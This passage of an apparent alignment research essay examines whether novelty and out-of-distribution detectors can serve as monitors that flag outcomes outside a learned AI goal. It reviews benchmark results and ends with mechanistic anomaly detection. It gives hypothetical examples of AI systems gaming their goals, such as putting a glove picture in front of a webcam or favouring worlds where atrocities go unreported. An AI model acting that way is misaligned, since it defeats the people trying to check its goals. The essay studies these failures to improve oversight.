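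Some researchers replace density with typicality, which measures whether an input has the properties that most training inputs have. Suppose the inputs are lists of 100 independent numbers drawn from N(0,1). The list with the highest density is all zeros, but nearly every list drawn has a length (the square root of the sum of its squares) close to 10. The list of zeros is therefore extremely atypical in length, but it is perfectly typical in its average, which is close to 0 for almost every list. The designer again chooses whether to use length or average.

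The best possible score, the outside density divided by the training density, doesn't depend on the coordinates, because the factor f′(x) appears in both densities and cancels. But as Le Lan and Dinh point out, using this score requires a guess about how the outside cases are distributed. For the ratio to track a goal's boundary, that guess would have to describe outcomes that violate the goal, including the ones nobody has thought of.

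### Repairs that Li and colleagues tested

Combining scores might help if each caught what the others missed. Li and colleagues added a distance score to a confidence score, and with some networks the sum did better on pictures of textures. It had no clear advantage on other outside images, and both scores fail when familiar and outside images have the same features.

Another repair is outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a chosen set of outside images. This improved detection on most of the tests, but accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered or corrupted pictures of familiar objects. The network had learned to do the same for unfamiliar images in general, including some it could otherwise have classified correctly.

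A classifier can also have an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained one on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. Negative examples of poisoned burritos had the same limitation.

They recommend first deciding whether a system should detect a change in its inputs or handle it well. A classifier used in a new hospital, for instance, should usually cope with images from a different scanner instead of rejecting them. If the aim is detection, they advise developers to separate new kinds of object from harmless changes in appearance. They think an extra class is the most natural fix if its examples represent what the system will encounter, but that this condition is often unrealistic. They also recommend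 pretraining on many classes, and call for methods that directly estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Even a perfect method of that kind would flag an acceptable burrito made in a new way, so a system checking a goal would need more than this.

### Whether better features are enough

A defender of novelty scores can accept nearly all of this and still think the proposal works, because a novelty score needs only to correlate with the boundary of the goal. Doctors use thermometers to check for infection, even though they measure only temperature, because fever and infection often occur together. Networks trained on very large and varied datasets might supply features that make the correlation strong, since they have learned far more distinctions than a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks.

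The best support for this reply comes from Barkley and colleagues. They used DINOv3, a family of image networks pretrained without class labels, and did not train the networks further. Their detector fitted a single average and covariance matrix to the features of familiar images, then measured the Mahalanobis distance from that average. The table gives its AUROC for three sizes of network. The first row uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with different classes. The other rows take their familiar images from 200 ImageNet classes and their unfamiliar images from SSB-hard and NINCO, two sets of similar but unknown classes.

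| Familiar and outside images | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 and SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 and NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

These are large gains, and a much more elaborate detector did about equally well with the largest network. The choice of features mattered more than the choice of score. The evidence on text is mixed. Using larger versions of the language model Qwen3 raised the AUROC from 0.856 to 0.903 on one benchmark, but on another the largest version reached only 0.951, while BERT, a much older model, reached 0.965.

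Li and colleagues also found that scale helps, though slowly on hard cases. The largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an irreducible error above 5% on new classes similar to the familiar ones. The best practical score also fell far short of the oracle, so the features contained differences that the scores did not capture.

Part of the benefit may come from prior exposure. Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose sharply when a network's pretraining data included the collection the outside images came from, although accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. Pretraining can't help in the same way with an outcome that nobody has yet produced, photographed or described, such as a molecular smiley face.

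Adapting a pretrained network to a task can also remove the advantage. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that training DINOv2 further on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four sets of outside images. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for networks trained on a narrow domain, such as satellite images or tissue samples. Features that all the classes share don't help to tell the classes apart, so training tends to suppress them. The network loses much of its ability to detect images from outside that domain as a result.

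Untuned DINOv2 features had the opposite weakness in their experiments. The share of outside images that passed (FPR@95) was 1.09% for images from other domains, but 81.21% for images of unknown classes within the same domain. The features clearly separated food photographs from satellite images, but did little to separate satellite images of unknown land types from those of known types.

This seems at odds with the high scores Barkley and colleagues report for similar classes. One likely reason, besides the newer networks, is that the classes in CIFAR and ImageNet are everyday objects that differ in many visible ways, whereas classes within a narrow domain may differ only in details. Checking a learned goal will often be more like the narrow case. A burrito system, for example, would mostly have to distinguish good burritos from bad ones rather than from unrelated objects.

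Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, compared detectors that saw only familiar data with a linear classifier that also had labelled outside examples. Across 19 tests on seven datasets of documents, text and images, the classifier reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and none of the other detectors matched it. The gap was small for office memos left out of training, where the best detector reached 0.937 and the classifier 0.985. It was much larger for online posts about Macintosh hardware, where the detectors reached 0.51 to 0.60 and the classifier 0.882.

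The same work includes a warning that a low score can be misread as a failure of the detector. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos only because the benchmark labelled them as outside, although both the network and the detector had trained on them. The detector had correctly scored memos as familiar. When Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

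## Novelty that matters and novelty that does not

Whether office memos should count as outside depends on what the detector is for, and the same is true of every label in a novelty benchmark. A difference from the training data is relevant novelty if it bears on whether an outcome meets the goal. It is irrelevant novelty if it leaves the verdict on the goal unchanged. In image classification, researchers call these semantic shift and covariate shift, and define them roughly as follows:

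semantic shift: Y_train ∩ Y_test = ∅

covariate shift: P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), but P_train(y given x) = P_test(y given x)

Here x is an image, y is its label, and Y is the set of labels that occur. In a semantic shift, the new images show classes that were absent from training. In a covariate shift, the images look different but each keeps the label it would have had before.

Both definitions depend on y, so applying them requires first choosing a set of labels. This is still true for vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for these models, defines both shifts by reference to the label set. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that has learned to recognise the eye disease diabetic retinopathy. An image of the same disease from an ultrawide-field camera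 is a covariate shift. For a technician sorting the images by camera, the relevant difference would be the new camera rather than the disease.

### The kitchen with a bed in it

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, imagine a photograph of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. The photograph is an anomaly for a program that classifies scenes. It is just as unusual for a program that recognises objects, but it should not lower that program's confidence that the bed is a bed. They conclude that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is too broad to be meaningful without a stated context.

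Ahmed and Courville make a similar complaint about benchmarks. Many test whether a detector can tell photographs of objects from photographs of house numbers, which differ so much in simple pixel statistics that a detector can succeed without distinguishing any objects. They prefer to hold out one class from a single collection. For example, a classifier might train on five kinds of spider, and the test would be whether a detector flags a sixth, the black widow.

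A network may also fail to learn the relevant difference, as when Li and colleagues' network represented dogs much like cats. If only one animal in the training data has fur, the network can recognise it by texture alone and then accept a furry animal with a quite different shape. Ahmed and Courville tried to prevent this by also training networks to predict how far each picture had been rotated. This improved detection of held-out classes, and on one dataset it raised classification accuracy from 85.5% to 89.0%. But the choice of extra task depends on a judgement about which features matter. Features that help with predicting rotation are probably useful for recognising objects, but less useful for grading fabrics by texture.

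### A cat at the boundary

In the kitchen example, stating the task is enough to determine which novelty matters. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a harder case, in which a classifier trained on pictures of dogs and vehicles is shown a picture of a cat. The classifier may have learned the concept "dog" or the concept "animal", since both fit all the training pictures. If it learned "dog", the cat is outside the concept. If it learned "animal", the cat is a new kind of animal inside the concept, much like an unfamiliar breed of dog.

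Suppose a park gate learns from these pictures to open for dogs and stay shut for vehicles. In one park, the keeper only wants to keep traffic out, so the cat may come in. In another, the keeper reserves the ground for exercising dogs, so the cat should stay out. Both gates learn from the same pictures and labels, so a novelty score computed from them is the same for the cat in both parks. Whatever the threshold, the detector will be wrong about the cat in one of the parks.

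The argument applies to any two goals that agree on all the training examples and disagree about a new outcome. A detector that has only the examples and the new input must give the same answer under both goals. If the goals are equally likely, it will be wrong half the time on such outcomes, whatever score it uses.

A designer can make the detector ignore differences that hardly ever matter. People seldom care about the lighting in a photograph, so ignoring it would suit most goals. This is a reasonable way to make the detector fit the intended goal more often, but it relies on knowledge about what people usually want, which the examples did not contain. It also doesn't help with the difference between cats and dogs, which matters for only some ordinary goals.

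People who build benchmarks can leave such cases out. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky wanted images that were clearly new relative to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. They widened each known class to the most general category that still separated it from the others, and excluded everything inside the wider categories. With dogs and vehicles as the known classes, this would exclude the cat. They also removed pairs that people confuse, such as violas and violins, and all organisms, because the word hierarchy behind ImageNet classifies organisms inconsistently. The final selection of classes took 20 hours of manual work. Excluding ambiguous cases makes the measurement cleaner, but a system with a learned goal will still meet them.

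### What detectors responded to in 2023

The finished dataset has 31,807 images from 637 new classes. The images come from the same larger collection as the ImageNet-1k photographs, so the two sets differ mainly in what they show. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the detectors. In every column, the detector should score the new classes as more novel than the known ones. The columns differ only in the form of the known images. "Renditions" are cartoons, tattoos and the like.

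| Detector | Ordinary photos | Corrupted photos | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

Maximum softmax probability is the confidence score from the previous section, and the nearest-neighbour score measures how far an image's features lie from those of the closest training images. The nearest-neighbour score's AUROC of 0.263 means that it ranks a random sketch of a known class as more novel than a random photograph of a new class about 74% of the time, compared with about 54% for maximum softmax probability. All nine detectors had AUROCs below 0.5 on both sketches and renditions. Someone who used the nearest-neighbour score to find new classes in an equal mixture of these sketches and photographs would probably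 select mostly sketches of known classes.

Distance from the training photographs doesn't fully explain why detectors pick out renditions, such as drawings, more easily than photographs of new classes, at least as Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured it. They used a separate network, trained without labels on other photographs, to measure each image's distance from the nearest ImageNet-1k photograph. Among images at similar distances, three newer detectors (Energy, ViM and ReAct) still picked out renditions more easily than new classes.

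They also give an example with a single photograph of an ostrich, a known class. At first, the classifier was almost 100% confident, and all three newer detectors rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. When they zoomed in, the classifier still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence, but ViM and ReAct rated it as more familiar than only about 61% of the new-class images. One photograph proves little by itself, but it shows that a small, irrelevant change can move a score.

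Another test used untrained networks with random weights. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky reason that nothing can be familiar to such a network, so every AUROC should be about 0.5. The AUROC for new classes was near 0.5, but the detectors rated blurred photographs as novel, and noisy photographs and renditions as familiar. This suggests that part of the response to blur and noise comes from the design of the network and the score, regardless of what the network has learned. Their reasoning is weaker for scores such as Mahalanobis distance, which compare an input with stored features of the training images. Even random features can carry some information about how those images look.

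Earlier benchmarks had partly hidden the problem. On OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from a different source than ImageNet's, the detector ASH-B beat the maximum softmax probability baseline by 5.5 percentage points. On the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, it was 0.3 points worse than the baseline, and no detector beat the baseline by as much as one point. Much of the apparent progress may have come from detecting the change of source.

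### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

A defender of novelty scores could say that flagging a sketch is no mistake. The sketch still shows an ostrich, but a classifier trained on photographs is more likely to misread it, so a warning is useful. On this view, the test should be whether the classifier's answer is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue for exactly this test. They define the scope of a classifier f as the inputs it gets right:

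D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where Ω(x) is the correct answer for x. An ideal monitor passes everything in D_f and rejects everything else, whether or not it is familiar.

One experiment illustrates the difference by brightening photographs in steps. A network's accuracy falls from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. There is no obvious step at which the photographs stop belonging to the training distribution. If the operator counted photographs at the first step as novel, a perfect novelty detector would reject them all, discarding about four correct answers for every wrong one at that step.

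Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect novelty detector, using records of where each image came from. They tried it in 54 scenarios, covering three datasets, nine sets of outside images for each, and two networks. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The errors it missed were on familiar images. It did worse with altered photographs and with images deliberately changed to cause errors.

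Even this figure depends on how common new classes are. Suppose a network with 93.7% accuracy receives 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 from new classes. It makes 630 errors on the familiar images and misclassifies every image from the new classes, so a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If only 100 images come from new classes, the same detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%.

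The two tests can also favour different detectors. In the ImageNet-OOD experiments, Max-Logit, which uses the classifier's raw output, was slightly better than maximum softmax probability at finding new classes (0.805 against 0.798) but worse at finding errors (0.841 against 0.869). Its small lead came from rating misclassified photographs of known objects as more familiar, which makes errors harder to catch. When the known images were sketches, maximum softmax probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.768, compared with only 0.472 for the nearest-neighbour score. The defender's reply therefore partly works for the confidence score, but not for the nearest-neighbour score.

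For a learned goal, f would be whether the system accepts an outcome, and Ω whether the outcome meets the intended goal. The monitor should flag outcomes where the two differ, such as a molecular smiley face that the system accepts. It doesn't need to flag an outcome that the system correctly rejects, however strange it is. This is a better target than unfamiliarity, but someone has to supply Ω. Guérin and colleagues could get it from the labels on their test images, but nobody has labelled the outcomes that cause trouble for a learned goal.

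Guérin and colleagues describe the new target as a way to evaluate monitors, not a new detector, and say that most existing methods can stay as they are. They also improved one monitor by leaving misclassified images out of the data that defined "normal", which raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study of how to set thresholds, uses the same target.

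### Telling a detector what to ignore

If the examples do not show which differences matter, designers can add that information, for example by naming the irrelevant properties, or nuisances, in advance. Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that detectors struggle with new objects that share a background with the training images. This is a practical problem because cameras often record normal and abnormal cases in the same place.

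Their remedy uses a training method from Puli (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. The method first removes the statistical link between nuisance and label, for instance by reweighting the training images. Suppose 90 of 100 dogs stand on grass and the other 10 on a road, while 90 of 100 vehicles stand on a road and the other 10 on grass. Weighting each image by P(label)/P(label given background) gives a dog on grass a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a dog on a road a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Dogs and vehicles now have equal total weight on grass, so grass no longer predicts "dog". The method then trains the network to produce features independent of the background under this weighting. Zhang and Ranganath report that detectors using such a network did substantially better than their ordinary counterparts.

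The designer has to tell the method what the nuisance is, and usually has to supply its value for each image. In Puli's work on predicting pneumonia from chest X-rays, for example, the nuisance was the part of the image outside the lungs. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) argues that robustness to such misleading correlations requires knowledge beyond the ordinary training data. If that knowledge is wrong, the detector can learn to ignore something important. A designer might list peanuts as a nuisance because they are harmless to most people, and training would then push the detector to ignore them even when the meal is for someone with a peanut allergy.

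### Telling a detector where to look

The opposite approach is to specify what is relevant and score only that. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (Kaur, Ji and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the training distribution from the intended distribution. The training images for a classifier of sitting and flying birds may show sitting birds only in trees, but its designers also intend it to handle birds sitting on snow or water. An input should count as out-of-distribution only if its relevant part is improbable under the intended distribution.

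The detector finds the relevant part of an image with a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel either to a known class or to the background. It then averages the network's confidence over the pixels assigned to known classes and flags the image if the average is low. In one test, the known classes were waterbirds and landbirds, and the outside images showed water or land with no bird. At the usual 95% threshold, the new detector flagged 99% of these empty landscapes, while five earlier detectors flagged between 23% and 42%. In a test on hair colour, where the outside images showed bald men, the new detector flagged 74% and the others flagged 16% to 29%.

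The new detector also raised fewer false alarms. Kaur and colleagues tested it on clear photographs taken by visually impaired people, which showed the same nine kinds of object that a classifier had learned from another collection. The classifier was 68% accurate on these photographs, not far below its 74% on the original collection. Earlier detectors tended to score these photographs as more novel than the original ones, but the new detector did not.

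These gains depend on giving the system a good deal of information in advance about which pixels matter. The segmentation network has to learn from images in which someone has marked the pixels belonging to each class. For handwritten digits, Kaur and colleagues instead used a rule that discards anything far from the centre of the image, which works because the digit is in the middle. The method also assumes that removing the background leaves the correct label unchanged. This is true for a bird on snow, but not for the kitchen with a bed in it if the task is to classify scenes, or for a peanut burrito if the detector removes the person about to eat it.

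In *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) use an image generator to turn a training picture into an artificial outlier, changing the object while keeping much of the background. For instance, a picture of a barn becomes one of an airliner in similar surroundings. The method locates the barn without pixel markings by comparing the generator's predictions with and without the label "barn" and finding where they differ most. Training on such pairs gave an AUROC of about 0.88 on new classes similar to the known ones, roughly six percentage points above earlier methods. The designers must still supply the label of each training picture and the names of things that count as outside, and the generator must already be able to draw those things.

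### Naming the goal in words

Vision-language models make it possible to give some of this information in words. CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. A detector can compare a picture with the names of the known classes and with other words:

S(x) = K / (K + O)

K is the sum of the picture's match scores with the known names, O is the sum for the other words, and a low S marks the picture as novel. Suppose the known names are "dog" and "vehicle", and a picture of a cat has match scores of 2 with "dog", 1 with "vehicle" and 7 with the other word "cat". S is then 3/(3 + 7), or 0.3, and the detector will probably flag the cat. If the designer had written "animal" instead of "dog" and left animal names off the list of other words, the cat could have scored high and passed. The designer therefore has to decide how general the goal is in order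 to settle whether the cat should pass.

Later measurements with such models are much better than those from 2023. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) used a large CLIP model and included the ImageNet-OOD images in its tests. The columns below match those in the earlier table.

| Detector | Ordinary photos | Corrupted photos | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.897 | 0.708 | 0.788 | 0.858 |
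| NegLabel | 0.884 | 0.810 | 0.877 | 0.895 |
| ClusterMine | 0.915 | 0.838 | 0.859 | 0.884 |

MCM uses only the names of the known classes, and NegLabel adds other words that are unlike them. On sketches, even MCM scored 0.858, while the best detector of 2023 had scored 0.464. The network and the scoring method both changed, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributed. CLIP models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, which probably include many sketches, so a sketch may no longer be very novel to them. Irrelevant differences still had an effect. On photographs of known objects that other researchers had selected because classifiers got them wrong, MCM fell to 0.642 and ClusterMine to 0.800.

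ClusterMine works without class names. It groups the training pictures by appearance, picks a name for each group from about 79,000 nouns and adjectives, and treats the unused words as describing things outside the concept. This saves the designer work, but it means the pictures determine how general the names are. Given only photographs of dogs and vehicles, it would probably choose "dog" or the names of breeds, even if the designer wanted to include all animals.

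Detectors do worse when known and unknown classes are closely related. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) splits the ImageNet classes so that, for example, dalmatians are known and Great Pyrenees dogs are not. Nine detectors built on CLIP reached AUROCs from 0.674 to 0.810. When the test also included pictures in other styles and of lower quality, all nine scores dropped by about 4 to 7 percentage points. On satellite images, where the classes were types of building and land use, no detector exceeded 0.565.

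A little training on the known classes didn't reliably improve detection of unknown ones. On photographs from wildlife cameras, Noda and colleagues found that training on 16 examples per class raised classification accuracy from under 15% to around 40% with two of the methods, but both were worse at detecting unknown species than MCM without that training. Names are useful only if the model can connect them to visible differences, so adding "poisoned burrito" to the list of outside words would not help it detect a poison that leaves the photograph unchanged.

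## Outcomes that look alike to the sensors

A detector that receives only photographs cannot detect a poison that leaves the photograph unchanged, however well its designers have described the goal. Yudkowsky made this point about the burrito problem, where two burritos can produce identical images even though only one is poisonous, so a boundary around images puts both on the same side. He concluded that a conservative concept has to cover the causes of the images, meaning the burritos themselves, as far as the system can model them.

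### The argument from identical inputs

The proof is short. Let w be an outcome, P the sensors and x = P(w) the input. A novelty score s is a function of x. If two outcomes satisfy P(w₁) = P(w₂), then

s(P(w₁)) = s(P(w₂))

This holds for any function s, including feature distance, confidence and density. A randomized detector could give the two outcomes different scores on one occasion, but each score would be equally likely for both. Remembering earlier inputs helps only if those inputs differed between the two outcomes, since x can stand for the whole record.

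The same reasoning applies to the system's goal concept if its only input is the photograph, and to a person who labels burritos from photographs. Neither they nor the novelty score can distinguish the poisoned burrito from the good one, so none of the three can be used to correct the others.

Premise 3 holds without exception only if no acceptable outcome produces the same input as an unacceptable one. The sensors don't have to record everything, and two good burritos can safely produce the same input.

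Often only some of the bad outcomes are invisible to the sensors. Suppose 40% of poisoned burritos give photographs with exactly the same distribution as photographs of good ones, while the other 60% are plainly discoloured. If a threshold passes 95% of good burritos, it also passes at least 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%, of the poisoned ones. No score can separate the invisible cases from good burritos better than chance, so the highest possible AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8.

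### Novelty in the world and novelty in the input

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, define novelty separately for the world, for the input and for the system that receives it. Their agent, a system that observes and acts, has access to the world only through a "perceptual operator" P, which includes the sensors and any processing outside the agent. The definitions also use a record E of all the world states the agent has been in, whether or not the agent remembers them. For a new world state w, the definitions are roughly as follows:

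world novelty: D_w(w′, w) > δ_w for every w′ in E

observation novelty: D_o(w′, w) > δ_o for every w′ in E

agent novelty: the agent assigns P(w) to a state reserved for novel inputs, or cannot assign it to any state

D_w measures how dissimilar two states are in the world, and D_o measures how dissimilar they are after passing through P. Their respective thresholds are δ_w and δ_o. Agent novelty corresponds to a detector's alarm, and the detector's threshold is part of the agent. In general, only an observer with full knowledge of the world could know for certain whether a state has world novelty.

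Regret is a separate quantity. It compares the loss ℓ from the agent's action a with the loss from the best available action a*:

regret = ℓ(w, a) − ℓ(w, a*)

Boult and colleagues distinguish world regret, which requires knowing the truth about w, from observation regret, which depends on what the sensors provide. If a system serves a poisoned burrito that looks normal in a photograph, its world regret is high, but its observation regret may be close to zero because serving the burrito was sensible given the photograph.

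Combining these quantities gives several kinds of novelty. The burrito examples in the table are additions to the original definitions.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible | New in the world, but not in the input | A new poison that leaves the photograph unchanged |
| Faux | Not new in the world, but new in the input or flagged by the agent | An ordinary burrito photographed during a transmission fault |
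| Ignored | New in the world or the input, but not flagged by the agent | A discoloured burrito that scores just below the threshold |
| Managed | New in the world, with little regret | A new wrapper colour that the system handles well |
| Nuisance | World regret and observation regret differ greatly | A poisoned burrito served because its photograph looked normal |

The kinds overlap. A new poison that doesn't show in the photograph is imperceptible and ignored, and it is also a nuisance if someone eats the burrito. Boult and colleagues use "nuisance" differently from the previous section, where it meant a property irrelevant to the label.

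In this vocabulary, premise 3 requires every outcome outside the goal to be an observation novelty. The framework makes it easier to say where a detector fails, but it doesn't supply the measures D_w and D_o, which depend on the task. Boult and colleagues warn against deciding too confidently in advance what matters to a task, because new states may affect it in unpredictable ways. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) replaces the three settings with one general definition. Its dissimilarity measure can ignore changes irrelevant to the task, but someone still has to know which changes those are.

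### Three changes to a balancing task

Boult and colleagues apply their definitions to CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The program fails if the pole tilts more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. It observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It can't directly observe gravity, the masses, the length of the pole or the strength of the push.

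To compare a familiar world with a changed one, Boult and colleagues start both from the same observed state, apply the same push and compare what the program would observe next:

D_o = average of (x_familiar − x_changed)²

Here x_familiar and x_changed are the next observations in the two worlds, and the average covers the states that arise while the program runs. This measure can detect a change in gravity without a gravity sensor, because gravity affects how the pole moves.

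A change in gravity is therefore both a world novelty and an observation novelty. Boult and colleagues found, to their surprise, that it did little harm. A near-optimal program balanced the pole just as well while still assuming the old gravity, except at extreme settings where even the best actions could fail.

A rough calculation helps explain why the same push still works when gravity is doubled. In the equation for the pole's rotation, gravity contributes 9.8 × sin 12°, or about 2.0, when the pole leans at the limit. A push of 10 on a cart and pole with a total mass of 1.1 contributes (10/1.1) × cos 12°, or about 8.9, in the opposite direction. Doubling gravity raises its contribution to about 4.1, which is still less than half that of the push.

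A steady sideways force on the cart is also novel in both the world and the input, but it does affect the program's performance. If a force of 8 acts against the push of 10, the remaining force of 2 contributes about 1.8, which is less than gravity's 2.0, so the push can no longer stop a pole at 12° from accelerating further. In the experiments, the program performed worse the more the real force differed from the force it assumed. When the sideways force exceeds the push, no choice of pushes can keep the pole up.

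The environment could also contain a second cart that the program can't observe and that never affects the first. Any change to the second cart makes D_w positive but leaves D_o at zero, so the novelty is imperceptible. The change is harmless if the task is only to balance the original pole. If the task included keeping the second cart from crashing, the same change could be disastrous, and the program would still receive the same observations.

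A detector that monitors the pole's motion could flag both the change in gravity and the sideways force, but it would need information about regret to determine that only the sideways force matters. That information would not help it detect the second cart, which would require another sensor.

### Things people value but do not observe

Engineers could fit a sensor to the second cart because they know what it is and where it is. Many things that people care about are harder to specify. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables, which are things a person infers instead of observing directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are latent variables, whereas the light reaching someone's eyes is observed directly.

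Wentworth models a person as choosing the action with the highest expected utility,

E[u(Z) given the action]

where Z stands for the latent variables and u says how good each state of them is. The person can only estimate Z, but cares about its true value. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out.

Suppose an AI system shows people pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They give low ranks to worlds where they notice mass graves in news photographs, but ordinary ranks to worlds where a genocide goes unreported, because the pictures don't show it. The system could learn that people object to news of genocide and then favour worlds where killings stay out of the news. A novelty detector given the same pictures would have no basis for flagging these worlds.

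One remedy is to tell the system to consider Z itself. This requires someone to work out what Z, a variable in a person's model of the world, corresponds to in reality. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. A complete physical description of the world wouldn't solve it on its own, since people cared about one another long before they knew about quantum fields. Some latent variables may correspond to nothing. If a person values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what a system should do to satisfy that value.

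If the system uses the person's model of the world, it may predict badly because that model is wrong in places, but a better model of its own may not contain the things the person values.

Wentworth doesn't think this is hopeless in every case. The concept "tree" picks out a pattern that even an alien could discover, because studying one tree provides information about others. Poison is probably a fairly easy case too, since toxicologists can say which substances harm people and at what doses. Happiness is harder, because a smile and a grimace can look the same, and an engineer adding a happiness sensor would first have to decide what it should measure.

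### Adding more sensors

Adding sensors still helps, because a new sensor can separate outcomes that the existing ones confuse and never makes two distinguishable inputs identical. In the earlier calculation, a toxin sensor solved the problem of the poisoned burrito but also caused a false alarm about a spice.

Several sensors also make it possible to check one reading against another. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) describes a system as a network of causes and effects in which every variable has a true value and a measured value. A measurement anomaly replaces only the measured value, while a mechanistic anomaly replaces the process that produces the true value, so its effects can spread to other variables.

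Suppose a refrigerator's thermometer shows 20 °C. If only the thermometer has failed, the bacteria in the chicken inside should stay at their usual level. If the refrigerator has failed, the bacteria will multiply, and a separate test can detect the increase.

The method assumes that anomalies occur independently. If three sensors each fail independently on 1% of occasions, all three fail together only once in a million occasions. A power cut or a saboteur can make them fail together much more often. If somebody has altered the three sensors to agree, they may provide no more evidence than one.

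No practical set of sensors covers every outcome. A burrito factory might poison a river and make people ill years later, in a town that its cameras and chemical tests don't cover. More sensors can shrink the set of outcomes that look alike, but designers have to think of a danger, or at least of the kind of measurement that would reveal it, before they can install the right one. The novelty detector was supposed to reduce this need to anticipate dangers.

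### Scoring the states of a world model

Designers could instead apply the detector to a model of what produces the sensor readings. A world model is a network that predicts how its surroundings will change, usually in response to a proposed action. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) describes an influential 2018 version by Ha and Schmidhuber, which compressed pictures from a video game into short lists of numbers and predicted future lists instead of whole pictures. A program could then learn to play the game entirely inside the model.

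*Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) adds a novelty detector to a world model. The detector scores each predicted state by its reconstruction error, and a planner that compares several possible action sequences penalizes each action that leads to a large error. This substantially improved the performance of DINO-WM, an existing world model. The method was designed to keep the planner where the model's predictions are reliable, which is useful but differs from keeping it within the goal.

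A model that estimates the present state from sensor readings will also assign two burritos the same state if their readings are identical. It can tell them apart only if it receives other information, such as the system's plan. Suppose one plan is to buy chicken at a shop and another is to synthesise the filling with a nanofactory. The finished burritos might look the same, but a model with enough knowledge of chemistry could predict that only the synthetic one contains a toxin. The detector could then score the predicted contents instead of the photograph.

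This works only if the model represents the toxin. If training rewards the model only for predicting pictures, and the toxin never affects those pictures, the model can predict them without learning about the toxin. Similarly, Li and colleagues' image network failed to separate dogs from cats because its task never required it to.

Even if the model represents the right things, someone has to identify them. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* gives the example of a strawberry that comes from a farm and that a user then places on a pedestal, and it treats the user's labels as the product of this whole chain of causes. If the same events accompany every positive example, the labels fit "there is a strawberry on the pedestal", but they also fit "the user has put something on the pedestal" and perhaps "the webcam shows something red". A system that learned a goal about webcam images of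 gloves could achieve it by putting a monitor in front of the webcam and displaying a picture of a glove.

A detector that scored every variable in the world model would have the problem of irrelevant novelty again, because it would react to a real strawberry from a new farm as well as to a plastic one. To avoid this, it would have to score only the variables that matter. The numbers inside a learned model have no labels, so a designer would have to search for the ones that represent the strawberry, and a network can spread that information over thousands of them. A designer who wanted to check burritos would have to do the same kind of search.

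### Asking whether an output has the usual cause

In 2022, Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection as a way around this search, and he worked on the idea with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The method identifies the desired outcome as the usual cause of a familiar observation. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it with the example of a diamond in a vault. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned about the world.

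Cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. In every training case, the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it does stay there. The designers find an explanation of how the model makes this prediction. For instance, the model may represent a stable arrangement of atoms that keeps reflecting light into the cameras in the same way.

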